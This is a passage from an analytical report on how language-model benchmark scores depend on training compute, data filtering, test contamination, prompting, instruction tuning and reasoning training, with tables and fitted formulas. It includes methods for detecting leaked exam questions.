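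| Model | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B on FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 26.3% |
| 7B on DCLM-Baseline | 0.14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 38.3% |
| 7B on FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² | 37.3% |
| 7B on DCLM-Baseline | 0.28 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.8% |
| 7B on DCLM-Baseline, code and maths | 2.6 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 63.7% |
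| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 66.2% |

A model trained on 0.14 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored about as well as one trained on 0.28 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, so at this scale the better text improved the score about as much as doubling the compute. With 0.28 trillion tokens, the DCLM-Baseline model scored 5 points higher than Llama 2 7B using a seventh of the compute, although Meta's training recipe also differed in ways other than the text.

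The second row is the most relevant to the flat start of the curve. The model in that row scored 13 points above chance with $5.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, whereas the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about twice that compute scored at or near chance. The compute needed to score above chance therefore depends heavily on the training text.

The two research groups disagree about which dataset is better. *SmolLM2* (2025), from the company that made FineWeb-Edu, compares models trained on 350 billion tokens of one dataset or the other. The FineWeb-Edu models scored higher on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, and the DCLM-Baseline models scored higher on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. The answer format may explain the reversal on MMLU. A filter that favours instruction-style text could teach a model to answer with letters, which does not help when the grader compares answer texts. Nobody has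 tested this explanation directly.

Later filters have added less. *Edu-QuRating* (September 2026) replaced FineWeb-Edu in a training mixture with text from a newer educational filter. The average score over all tests rose, but the gains on MMLU and MMLU-Pro were close to zero. Each mixture had only one training run. Educational filtering also helps some tests much more than others. In *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025), a model trained on knowledge-enriched text clearly beat a web-only model on a variant of MMLU, but the two scored about the same on HellaSwag.

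### Text that resembles the exam

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a study with Apple researchers that explicitly selected pretraining data to match benchmarks. The researchers converted 10 million web pages and the practice questions of ten benchmarks into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts are similar. For each question, they ranked all the pages by similarity, then scored each page by its best rank for any question. They trained a classifier on these scores and used it to select the top 10% of a much larger pool.

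Choosing text for one benchmark at a time produced enormously different results. Each row below is for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, using $5.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP.

| Text chosen to resemble | MMLU | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0% | 50.8% | 25.3% | 69.7% |
| HellaSwag | 28.7% | 61.5% | 15.6% | 69.0% |
| TriviaQA | 42.2% | 50.4% | 48.8% | 65.7% |
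| WinoGrande | 27.7% | 59.8% | 21.7% | 72.2% |
| All ten benchmarks | 48.9% | 59.9% | 40.4% | 71.0% |

Models trained with the same compute scored either near chance or above 50% on MMLU, depending on which web pages were in their training data. The pages could raise the score without containing the test questions. Removing overlaps with the test questions changed the average score over the ten benchmarks by 0.2 points, and even the best-ranked pages were only moderately similar to any question.

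The researchers also trained more than 500 models of different sizes and fitted a curve for each dataset. On one pool of web text, selecting pages for all ten benchmarks raised MMLU scores as much as training on the unfiltered pool with 5.2 times the compute. The equivalent multiplier was 10.4 on ARC Easy and 1.8 on WinoGrande. The MMLU multiplier is 0.72 orders of magnitude, which adds about 21 points at the steepest part of the sigmoid fitted earlier to the Gopher models and much less near either end.

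The size of the shift probably shrinks as compute grows. Small models did best on the top 3% of the text, while models at $10^{23}$ FLOP did best on about the top 30%. The researchers fitted the best percentage to keep as

$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

Extrapolated far beyond the data, this formula reaches 100% at about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, where filtering would no longer help. The extrapolation is crude, but it is a reason not to apply a fivefold saving measured on small models to a frontier training run. Strict filtering also leaves too little text for such a run. Keeping 10% of that pool yields 630 billion tokens, whereas Llama 3 used 15 trillion.

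With 1.4 trillion training tokens, the targeted model averaged 44.2 on 39 benchmarks that had not been used to choose its training text, against 46.3 for DCLM-Baseline. At this larger scale it had no advantage on MMLU either, scoring 62.6% against 63.1%. DCLM-Baseline's filter was also partly targeted, since Li and colleagues chose its classifier's examples by checking which ones raised benchmark scores.

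Such changes helped OLMo 1.7-7B score 24 points higher on MMLU than the first OLMo-7B, with the same number of parameters. The Allen Institute for AI announced the new model in April 2024. (OLMo 1.7-7B appears as OLMo-7B-0424 in the earlier comparisons of answer formats.) The institute had filtered its web text more strictly and used more varied sources, including Flan, a collection of question-answering and instruction tasks. It also added a final training stage on a curated subset and doubled the length of text the model could read at once.

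Because these changes were made at the same time, nobody can say how much each contributed. But the lettered score began rising long before the final stage, so that stage cannot be the whole cause. The cloze score hardly changed, so most of the gain came from learning to answer by letter. Flan's practice questions are a plausible source of that skill.

Microsoft trained its Phi models on textbook-like passages and exercises written by larger models, mixed with heavily filtered web text. Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. After instruction tuning, it scored 70.9% on MMLU. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 68.4% with almost ten times the pretraining compute. This comparison leaves out the compute of the larger models that wrote part of Phi-3-mini's training data.

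Phi models may score well on MMLU only because their training prepared them for it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested many models on MMLU-CF, a new exam whose test questions they keep secret. Phi-3-mini scored 57.9% and Llama 3 8B scored 57.3%, so Phi-3-mini still matched a model trained with more compute. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 17.0 points lower on the new exam than on MMLU, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.5 points lower. This is evidence against simple memorisation, but not against targeting, since a model trained on exam-like exercises should also do well on a new exam in the same format. The team that wrote the exam works at Microsoft, which also developed the Phi models.

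Pretraining data now often includes question-and-answer text. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset, one of the two pools in the Apple study, has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion come from web pages that a model rewrote in various styles, including questions and answers. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 60.8% on MMLU after training on 1.4 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC without further filtering, against 54.6% for the other pool. The pools differ in other ways, such as how thoroughly their makers removed duplicates.

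Researchers differ on when exam-targeted training becomes cheating. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) counts a model as contaminated if it has trained on questions from the same source as the exam, even if it never saw the test questions. *Skill-Mix* (2023) calls training on imitations of test questions "cramming for the leaderboard", and notes that a strong model can generate such imitations from a few examples. Under the first definition, much current pretraining text would count as contamination.

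### Finding leaked questions in the training text

A developer can search the training text for exam questions. A common rule is to remove any document that shares 13 consecutive words with a test question. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes this rule for FineMath, a set of mathematical web pages. Li and colleagues looked for pages that contained the last sentence of an MMLU question and at least one of its answer options. They deleted the matching text, which included many false matches, and trained the model again. The score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaked questions did not explain their gains.

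Searches for matching words miss paraphrased questions, which Nemotron-CC's rewritten pages could contain for MMLU. Harder exams do not avoid the problem either, since *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that neither MMLU-Pro nor the corrected version of MMLU was systematically checked for overlap with pretraining text.

Estimates of how much of MMLU has leaked are rough. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched for 513 MMLU questions, counted 13.8% as contaminated, and estimated that this raised scores by 3 to 5 points, depending on the category. The highest rate, 66.7% in philosophy, is based on only nine questions.

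### Getting a model to recite the exam

Outsiders usually can't see a model's training text, but they can sometimes get the model to reproduce it. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave base models five solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some wrote out the exam's next questions in order, with all the options and the correct answers, which would be very unlikely if they had never seen the test.

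The worst case was ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which Baidu released in 2026. Qin and colleagues recalculated its scores with every recited question marked wrong, which is harsh because the model would have got many of those questions right anyway. The last column below gives a fairer estimate, which we calculated from their figures as the score on the questions the model did not recite.

| Exam | Published questions | Share recited | Recited questions marked wrong | Score on the other questions |
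|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.9% | 6.9% | 80.6% | 86.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 85.4% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 80.1% | 17.2% | 86% |
| GPQA | 59.2% | 34.6% | 32.8% | 50% |

By this estimate, leaked questions added about half a point on MMLU and 9 points on GPQA. ERNIE's GPQA score on the questions it did not recite is about the same as DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's 50.9% on the whole exam, so ERNIE's 8-point lead disappears. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited no GPQA questions. The estimate could be too low, since a model may have memorised questions that it did not recite. It could also be off if the recited questions were easier or harder than the rest.

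The other three models in the study recited at most 0.5% of MMLU and none of GPQA. Larger leaks therefore affect only some models, but a single contaminated model can distort a curve that has few points near its training compute.

### Rewritten and new exams

Rewording a question should lower the score of a model that has memorised it, but not of one that knows the subject. However, it is difficult to reword a question without making it harder. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the rewritten exam by Zhao, Huang and colleagues. That drop of 14.6 percentage points may partly reflect difficulty rather than contamination, because the researchers deliberately picked harder questions. They also report scores at each stage of rewriting.

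| Stage | GPT-4o | Change |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% | |
| New questions, before rewriting | 79.8% | −8.2 |
| Questions reworded | 78.6% | −1.2 |
| Options shuffled | 77.9% | −0.7 |
| "None of the other choices" replaces an option in about half the questions | 73.4% | −4.5 |

Rewording and shuffling are the only changes that leave the difficulty roughly the same, and together they lower the score by 1.9 points. The last step makes the exam harder even for a model that hasn't memorised it. Memorisation of MMLU may account for some of the 8.2-point drop, but the harder questions account for an unknown share.

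*Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo did 15.7% worse on rewritten MMLU questions than on the originals. It found smaller drops on GSM8K and interpreted the difference as a sign that models had memorised the knowledge exams. However, it applied five kinds of rewriting to MMLU and only two to GSM8K, so the larger drop may partly reflect larger changes to the questions.

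GSM1k is a set of new school maths problems written to match GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) found that models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models more likely to generate GSM8K's own problems tended to drop further, which suggests that some questions had leaked into their training data. The leading models of the time dropped little or not at all.

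Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested how well rewording questions detects leaks. They analysed copies of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or HellaSwag. These copies scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, after subtracting the same gap for an uncontaminated model. Copies trained only on the official practice questions showed no such gap. The subtraction was needed because on HellaSwag even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, which were harder.

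The original and paraphrased questions ranked 47 public models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997. In 95% of cases, the extra gap was 3.5 points or less. The largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. These models date from around 2023 and 2024, so the result doesn't cover later ones such as ERNIE-5.5.

A stable ranking is less reassuring for a plot of score against compute, which depends on the scores themselves. If every model gained 5 points from leaks, the ranking would not change but the curve would be 5 points too high. Xiao and Cheng's method measures each model against Llama 2, so it would not detect this gain if Llama 2 had the same leak. It also does not detect models trained on paraphrased questions. Testing on new questions identified those models, with a gap of 33.4 points between their scores on the paraphrases and on the new questions.

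### Older exams against newer ones

A model can't have trained on an exam written after its training text was collected. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) tested GPT-3 models and several open models on datasets from before and after their training text was collected. The models did better on the older datasets, after an adjustment for difficulty.

Dates alone are often not enough to measure the effect of contamination. Xiao and Cheng grouped models by whether an exam existed when the models were trained. In one set of 12 models, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean comparison. In a larger set, the few old models were also much weaker, and on GSM8K the estimated effect was positive or negative depending on how they averaged the questions.

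Zhang and colleagues used one maths test to predict another. They took scores on MATH-500, a sample of older competition problems, and on AIME 2025, a competition held in February 2025. If $m$ is a model's MATH-500 score and $y$ its AIME score, both between 0 and 1, they fitted

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{m}{1-m} + \gamma\,P + \varepsilon$$

where $P$ is 1 for models released after the AIME problems became public and 0 for earlier ones. A positive $\gamma$ would mean that the later models did better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict, as they would if they had trained on its problems.

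With 90 models, the estimate of $\gamma$ was positive, but a value that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the true value were zero. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of inflated AIME scores but could not rule out a modest amount of inflation. The test assumes that MATH-500 is equally contaminated for older and newer models. If newer models had memorised more of MATH-500, their predicted AIME scores would be too high, which would hide inflation on AIME.

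## Prompting, instruction tuning and reasoning at answer time

A model's exam score can still change a great deal after pretraining ends, even though its pretraining compute and training text are fixed. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) reports that its Qwen3-1.7B base model scores 62.6% on MMLU and 36.8% on MMLU-Pro. *RLP* (2025) reports 44.9% and 24.0% for the same model before applying a new training method. Because the model is the same, the 18-point gap on MMLU must come from the testing procedure. Even on the steepest part of the curve fitted earlier to the Gopher models, a gain of 18 points takes about four times the compute.

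Changes made after pretraining can shift the curve to the left, as a better training recipe does, which is equivalent to multiplying every model's training compute by the same factor. If that factor is larger for stronger models, the curve gets steeper. A method could also raise every score by the same number of points, but models near chance usually gain little from any of the methods below.

### Prompt wording and option order

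Wang and colleagues tested models with 24 reasonable prompts. Changing the prompt typically moved an MMLU score by 4 to 5 points, and by at most 11.0. On MMLU-Pro it moved scores by about 2 points, and by at most 3.7. On the steepest part of the Gopher curve, raising the score by 5 points takes about 1.5 times the compute, and raising it by 11 points takes about 2.3 times.

Worked examples in the prompt have an effect of similar size. Five examples raised the largest GPT-3's MMLU score by about 6 points, the same gain as using about 1.5 times the compute on the curve fitted to the GPT-3 scores. The smaller GPT-3 models stayed near 25% with or without the examples. These results fit a left shift of the curve, because a shift of that size would add less than a point to the smaller models' scores.

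The order of the answer options has a large effect on whether a model gets a single question right. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reordered the options of each question to find the model's highest and lowest possible scores. GPT-4 scored 57% on MMLU's abstract algebra questions in their original order, 80% with the most favourable orders and 27% with the least favourable, so its answers to about half the questions were right in some orders and wrong in others. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, the range was 2% to 72%. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not remove the effect.

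Newer models are still sensitive to the order of answer options. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the options in 1,140 MMLU questions and all 1,172 ARC Challenge questions so that each option appeared in every position. They counted how often a model's choice changed in at least one rotation.

| Model | MMLU score | MMLU choices that changed | ARC Challenge score | ARC Challenge choices that changed |
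|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

A model guessing at random would change its choice on 98% of four-option questions. Llama-3.1-8B's answers are therefore far from random, but more than half of them depend on the order of the options.

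These changes mostly cancel out in an exam score. If 20% of a model's answers on the full MMLU were coin tosses between right and wrong, shuffling the options again would move its score by only about 0.2 points (one standard deviation). Order affects the score more if the model picks one letter more often than the others and that letter is also correct more often, as with the small models on high school statistics.

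### Chain of thought

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, either by including worked examples in the prompt or by asking for step-by-step reasoning. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed it as an emergent technique, meaning one that does nothing or does harm until models are large enough. On maths word problems, it began to beat direct answers with the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA, trained with $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps, it began to help with PaLM 62B, trained with $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

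*Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the technique still needs a model of sufficient size, but that this size is shrinking as developers finetune models for it. Size here means parameters, and modern small models use far more compute per parameter. Qwen trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, took

$$C \approx 6 \times (0.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.6 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

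This is the same as the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA. So the fact that chain of thought works in today's small models is no evidence that it needs less compute than it did in 2022.

The 2022 list itself contains better evidence against a fixed threshold. Finetuning LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions helped models with as few as 40 million parameters, trained with about $9 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, roughly 1,500 times less compute than the threshold for word problems. The compute needed for written steps to help depends on the task and on whether the model has been trained to write them out.

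It also depends on the exam. Wang and colleagues compared direct answers with chain of thought on two exams.

| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, with steps | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 66.0% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0% | 79.4% | 47.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
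| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |

Gemma-7B and Llama 3 8B were both trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP, yet writing out steps lowered their MMLU scores by about 4 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the knowledge questions that make up most of MMLU. On such questions, writing out steps mainly gives a weak model more chances to make a mistake.

On MMLU-Pro, chain of thought makes the curve of score against training compute steeper. By the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated for that exam, the gain for Llama 3 8B equals that from about doubling training compute, and the gain for GPT-4o equals that from increasing it about 14-fold. Instruction tuning may explain part of this difference, because Llama 3 8B and Gemma-7B are base models in this comparison and the other three models are not.

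A model can also gain from reasoning because it does poorly when answering directly. In Hanna and Feng's tests, asking for reasoning raised MMLU scores by 7.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 6.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama model, which is instruction-tuned, rose from 59.1% to 65.6%, slightly below the 66.6% that the Llama 3 8B base model got by answering directly in Wang and colleagues' tests. The two tests used different prompts and different numbers of questions, but reasoning seems mainly to have made up for the tuned model's trouble with answering immediately.

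### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a base model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it follows new instructions without worked examples. Wei and colleagues report that in Google's first experiments, instruction tuning hurt models trained with $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP (8 billion parameters) or less and helped only at about $10^{23}$ FLOP. That would make the curve steeper, because it lowers the weak models' scores and raises the strong models' scores.

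This threshold also turned out to be too high. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, and OpenAI tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model that human raters preferred to much larger ones. UnifiedQA, also based on T5, already scored well above chance on MMLU with about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP of training compute.

Instruction tuning has produced modest gains for large models on knowledge exams. Google's Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 540B, scored 75.2% on MMLU in 2022, against 69.3% for PaLM. Tuning accounts for only part of that gain, because Flan-PaLM's score also came from a vote among many solutions the model wrote to each question. Wang and colleagues reported MMLU-Pro scores for three models before and after tuning. Llama 3 8B rose from 35.4% to 41.0%, Llama 3 70B from 52.8% to 56.2%, and Mixtral 8x7B from 41.0% to 43.3%. The smaller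 Llama gained at least as much as the larger one, so these results don't suggest that tuning makes scores rise faster with training compute.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in thousands of open-weight models when they compared official base models with the capability boundary for tuned models. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the base models were far below the boundary. On MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, tuning added much less across the whole range of compute. On MMLU-Pro, even the best of many attempts at tuning added little, which makes the small gap stronger evidence.

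A short period of tuning can teach a model a method for solving equations but not the thousands of facts it would need for MMLU-Pro. The gains from tuning also depend on grading. The leaderboard that supplied most of the scores has models write out their answers on MATH and IFEval, but on MMLU-Pro and GPQA it compares the probabilities they assign to the answer options. A tuned model therefore gets no benefit on those two exams from writing out its reasoning, which raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 19 points.

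### Training a model to reason

Since late 2024, developers have trained models specifically to reason at length before they answer. Qwen reports that it did this for its largest Qwen3 models by first collecting maths, coding, logic and science problems with answers it could check, and removing those that an earlier model could solve without reasoning. Another model wrote long solutions to the rest. Qwen discarded solutions that were wrong, repetitive or clearly guesses, and briefly trained the new models on some of the remaining ones.

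In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote many answers to each of 3,995 problems, a program checked them, and training made the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. Over 170 training steps, the 235-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. Qwen then taught the model to answer with or without long reasoning on request, and ran further reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of tasks. It trained the small Qwen3 models mostly by distillation, in which a small model learns to match a large one's output probabilities. Distillation took a tenth of the computing time of the full procedure and gave better results.

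The effect on exams is uneven. This table compares the scores Qwen reports for its base models with the scores Lei and colleagues report for the finished models. The ranges for the finished models cover several settings for how much they may reason. Compute is $6ND$, where $N$ for the largest model counts only the 22 billion parameters it uses for each token.

| Qwen3 model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | MMLU, base | MMLU, finished | MMLU-Pro, base | MMLU-Pro, finished |
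|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 8.6 × 10²³ | 73.0% | 69–75% | 50.6% | 53–58% |
| 32B | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 83.6% | 80–85% | 65.5% | 66–69% |
| 235B | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 87.8% | 84–88% | 68.2% | 78–82% |

On MMLU, post-training changed scores less than the evaluation setting did. On MMLU-Pro, the largest model gained 10 to 14 points from post-training, even though Qwen had also let the base models write out steps. The gains don't rise steadily with compute, so it's unclear from them whether post-training makes the curve steeper.

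GPQA shows larger gains, such as the 23 points that reasoning added to Grok 4 Fast's score in Vals AI's tests. Among Qwen3's base models, it took about 53 times the pretraining compute to gain the same number of points, from 26.8% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 49.5% for the 32-billion one. (The steps in between were irregular. The 14-billion model scored 39.9%, less than the 8-billion one's 44.4%, but on 198 questions each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.)

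Reasoning helps much less when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. *RLP* applied reinforcement learning to ordinary pretraining text, rewarding Qwen3-1.7B for writing thoughts that helped it predict what came next. The model's score rose from 54.2% to 76.9% on GSM8K and from 24.0% to 30.6% on MMLU-Pro, but stayed close to chance on GPQA (27.5% before, 26.8% after). Its MMLU score rose by 6 points to 50.9%, still 12 points below the score Qwen reports for the original base model, so part of the gain may come from handling the test format better.

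### Scores against tokens spent

Users can often set how long a reasoning model thinks. Qwen stops the reasoning at a chosen number of tokens and inserts a sentence telling the model to answer now. Qwen reports that higher token limits consistently improved results across various tasks.

Reasoning can lower scores when the token limit is tight. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved only 18.0% of GSM8K problems with reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens per response, against 87.5% with reasoning off. Nearly all of the responses with reasoning ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Reasoning caught up only at a limit of 2,048 tokens, and even then it brought no gain on this easy test, though the model used an average of 744 tokens with reasoning and 153 without.

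*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that kept reasoning indefinitely on many prompts and scored near zero unless the testers set a token limit. The testers chose 32,000 tokens, which they call generous but arbitrary. A different limit could change a model's score.

The clearest formula that combines training compute with compute at answer time comes from coding tests. Krajewski and colleagues let a model make $k$ attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt passed. For training compute $C$ and a solved share $Q$, they fitted

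$$\log(-\log Q) = \log A + \alpha \log C + \beta \log k + \delta \log C \log k$$

At a fixed training compute, the formula is a straight line in $\log k$, so extra attempts raise the score along the same S-shaped curve as extra training compute. The line is steeper for models with more training compute, so the curve of score against training compute is steeper when more attempts are allowed. The formula was fitted to runs below $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP with at most 32 attempts, and it predicted the other results on HumanEval to within 2.8 points on average.

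Counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds doesn't work on a multiple-choice exam, because a random guesser with four attempts at a four-option question would pick the right letter at least once 68% of the time. Testers instead take a vote over the attempts. With many attempts, the vote will almost always be right if the model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of the others 20%, but almost always wrong if the model picks a wrong option most often. Voting therefore makes the curve for each question steeper, but it raises the exam score only if the right option is the most common answer on enough of the questions where the model's answers vary. In Hanna and Feng's tests, a vote over the four rotations of the options, with reasoning, gave the best score in seven of the eight combinations of model and exam.

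### Counting reinforcement-learning compute

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains how to count the compute. Writing an answer of $D$ tokens with a model of $N$ parameters takes $2ND$ FLOP, and training on that answer takes another $6ND$, so each answer costs $8ND$. One method in the same paper had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight answers of about 3,000 tokens to each question:

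$$8 \times 8 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times 3{,}000 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP per question}$$

Training ran for 500 steps of 128 questions each and used about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Pretraining a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens, about what Qwen used for the generation before Qwen3, takes $7.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, almost 9,000 times as much.

The 170 steps that raised Qwen3's AIME score by 15 points probably also used little compute compared with pretraining. If every step had used 10,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, the total would be about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or 0.06% of pretraining. Developers of the leading models may use a much larger share, but they rarely publish the figure.

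Using a larger share of training compute for reinforcement learning could make sense. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They varied the compute used for each stage to find the best split. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. For larger models, their fitted formula gives a best share of about 20% to 28%. Chess is much narrower than an exam, so these percentages may not apply to language models.

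### More than one compute axis

Plotting scores against pretraining compute alone puts a base model, its instruction-tuned version and its reasoning version at the same horizontal position, although their scores can differ by more than 20 points. Including compute from the other stages barely separates them, because adding 0.06% to a model's total moves its point by less than a thousandth of an order of magnitude. Answering all of MMLU-Pro with 10,000 tokens per question would take Qwen3's largest model about $5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, a millionth of its pretraining compute. A FLOP used for reinforcement learning or reasoning can raise a score far more than a FLOP of pretraining, so each kind of compute needs its own axis.

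Shen and colleagues worked out a version with two axes. For a model with $N$ parameters pretrained on $T$ tokens, they write the score after reinforcement learning as

$$R = f\big(L_{\text{pt}}(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss, $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement-learning compute, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount, $10^{20}$ FLOP. The function $f$ gives the score at the reference amount, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. Both increase with more pretraining. Suppose one model scores 40% at the reference amount and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, and a model with more pretraining scores 50% and gains 7. With a hundredth of the reinforcement-learning compute, they would score 30% and 36%. The additional reinforcement learning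 widens the gap between them from 6 points to 10, so scores rise more steeply with pretraining compute.

In the chess experiments, pretraining loss predicted how models ranked after reinforcement learning almost perfectly, provided they had enough of that training. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. But the formula describes only the middle of the curve, because it is a straight-line approximation to a sigmoid. They used this approximation because most runs were too short to show the ceiling. The fitted slopes were too small on easy puzzles that strong models had nearly mastered.

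Hardly any exam data vary pretraining, reinforcement learning and answer-time compute separately. Shen and colleagues needed 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning on small chess models to study the first two. Public language models don't provide such combinations, because developers tend to increase every kind of compute from one generation to the next, so it isn't possible to tell from their scores how much each kind contributed.

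Even a single model's compute is hard to divide among pretraining, reinforcement learning and answering. Qwen's small models learned to reason from a large one, and it is unclear whether to count the large model's training. *RLP* applies reinforcement learning to pretraining text, which makes the two kinds of training harder to separate. The number of tokens a model uses to answer depends on the tester's limit as well as on the model, and reinforcement learning can change how much a model writes. A usable plot would need at least the pretraining compute, the reinforcement-learning compute and the average number of tokens per answer for every score, but most scores are published without any of these.
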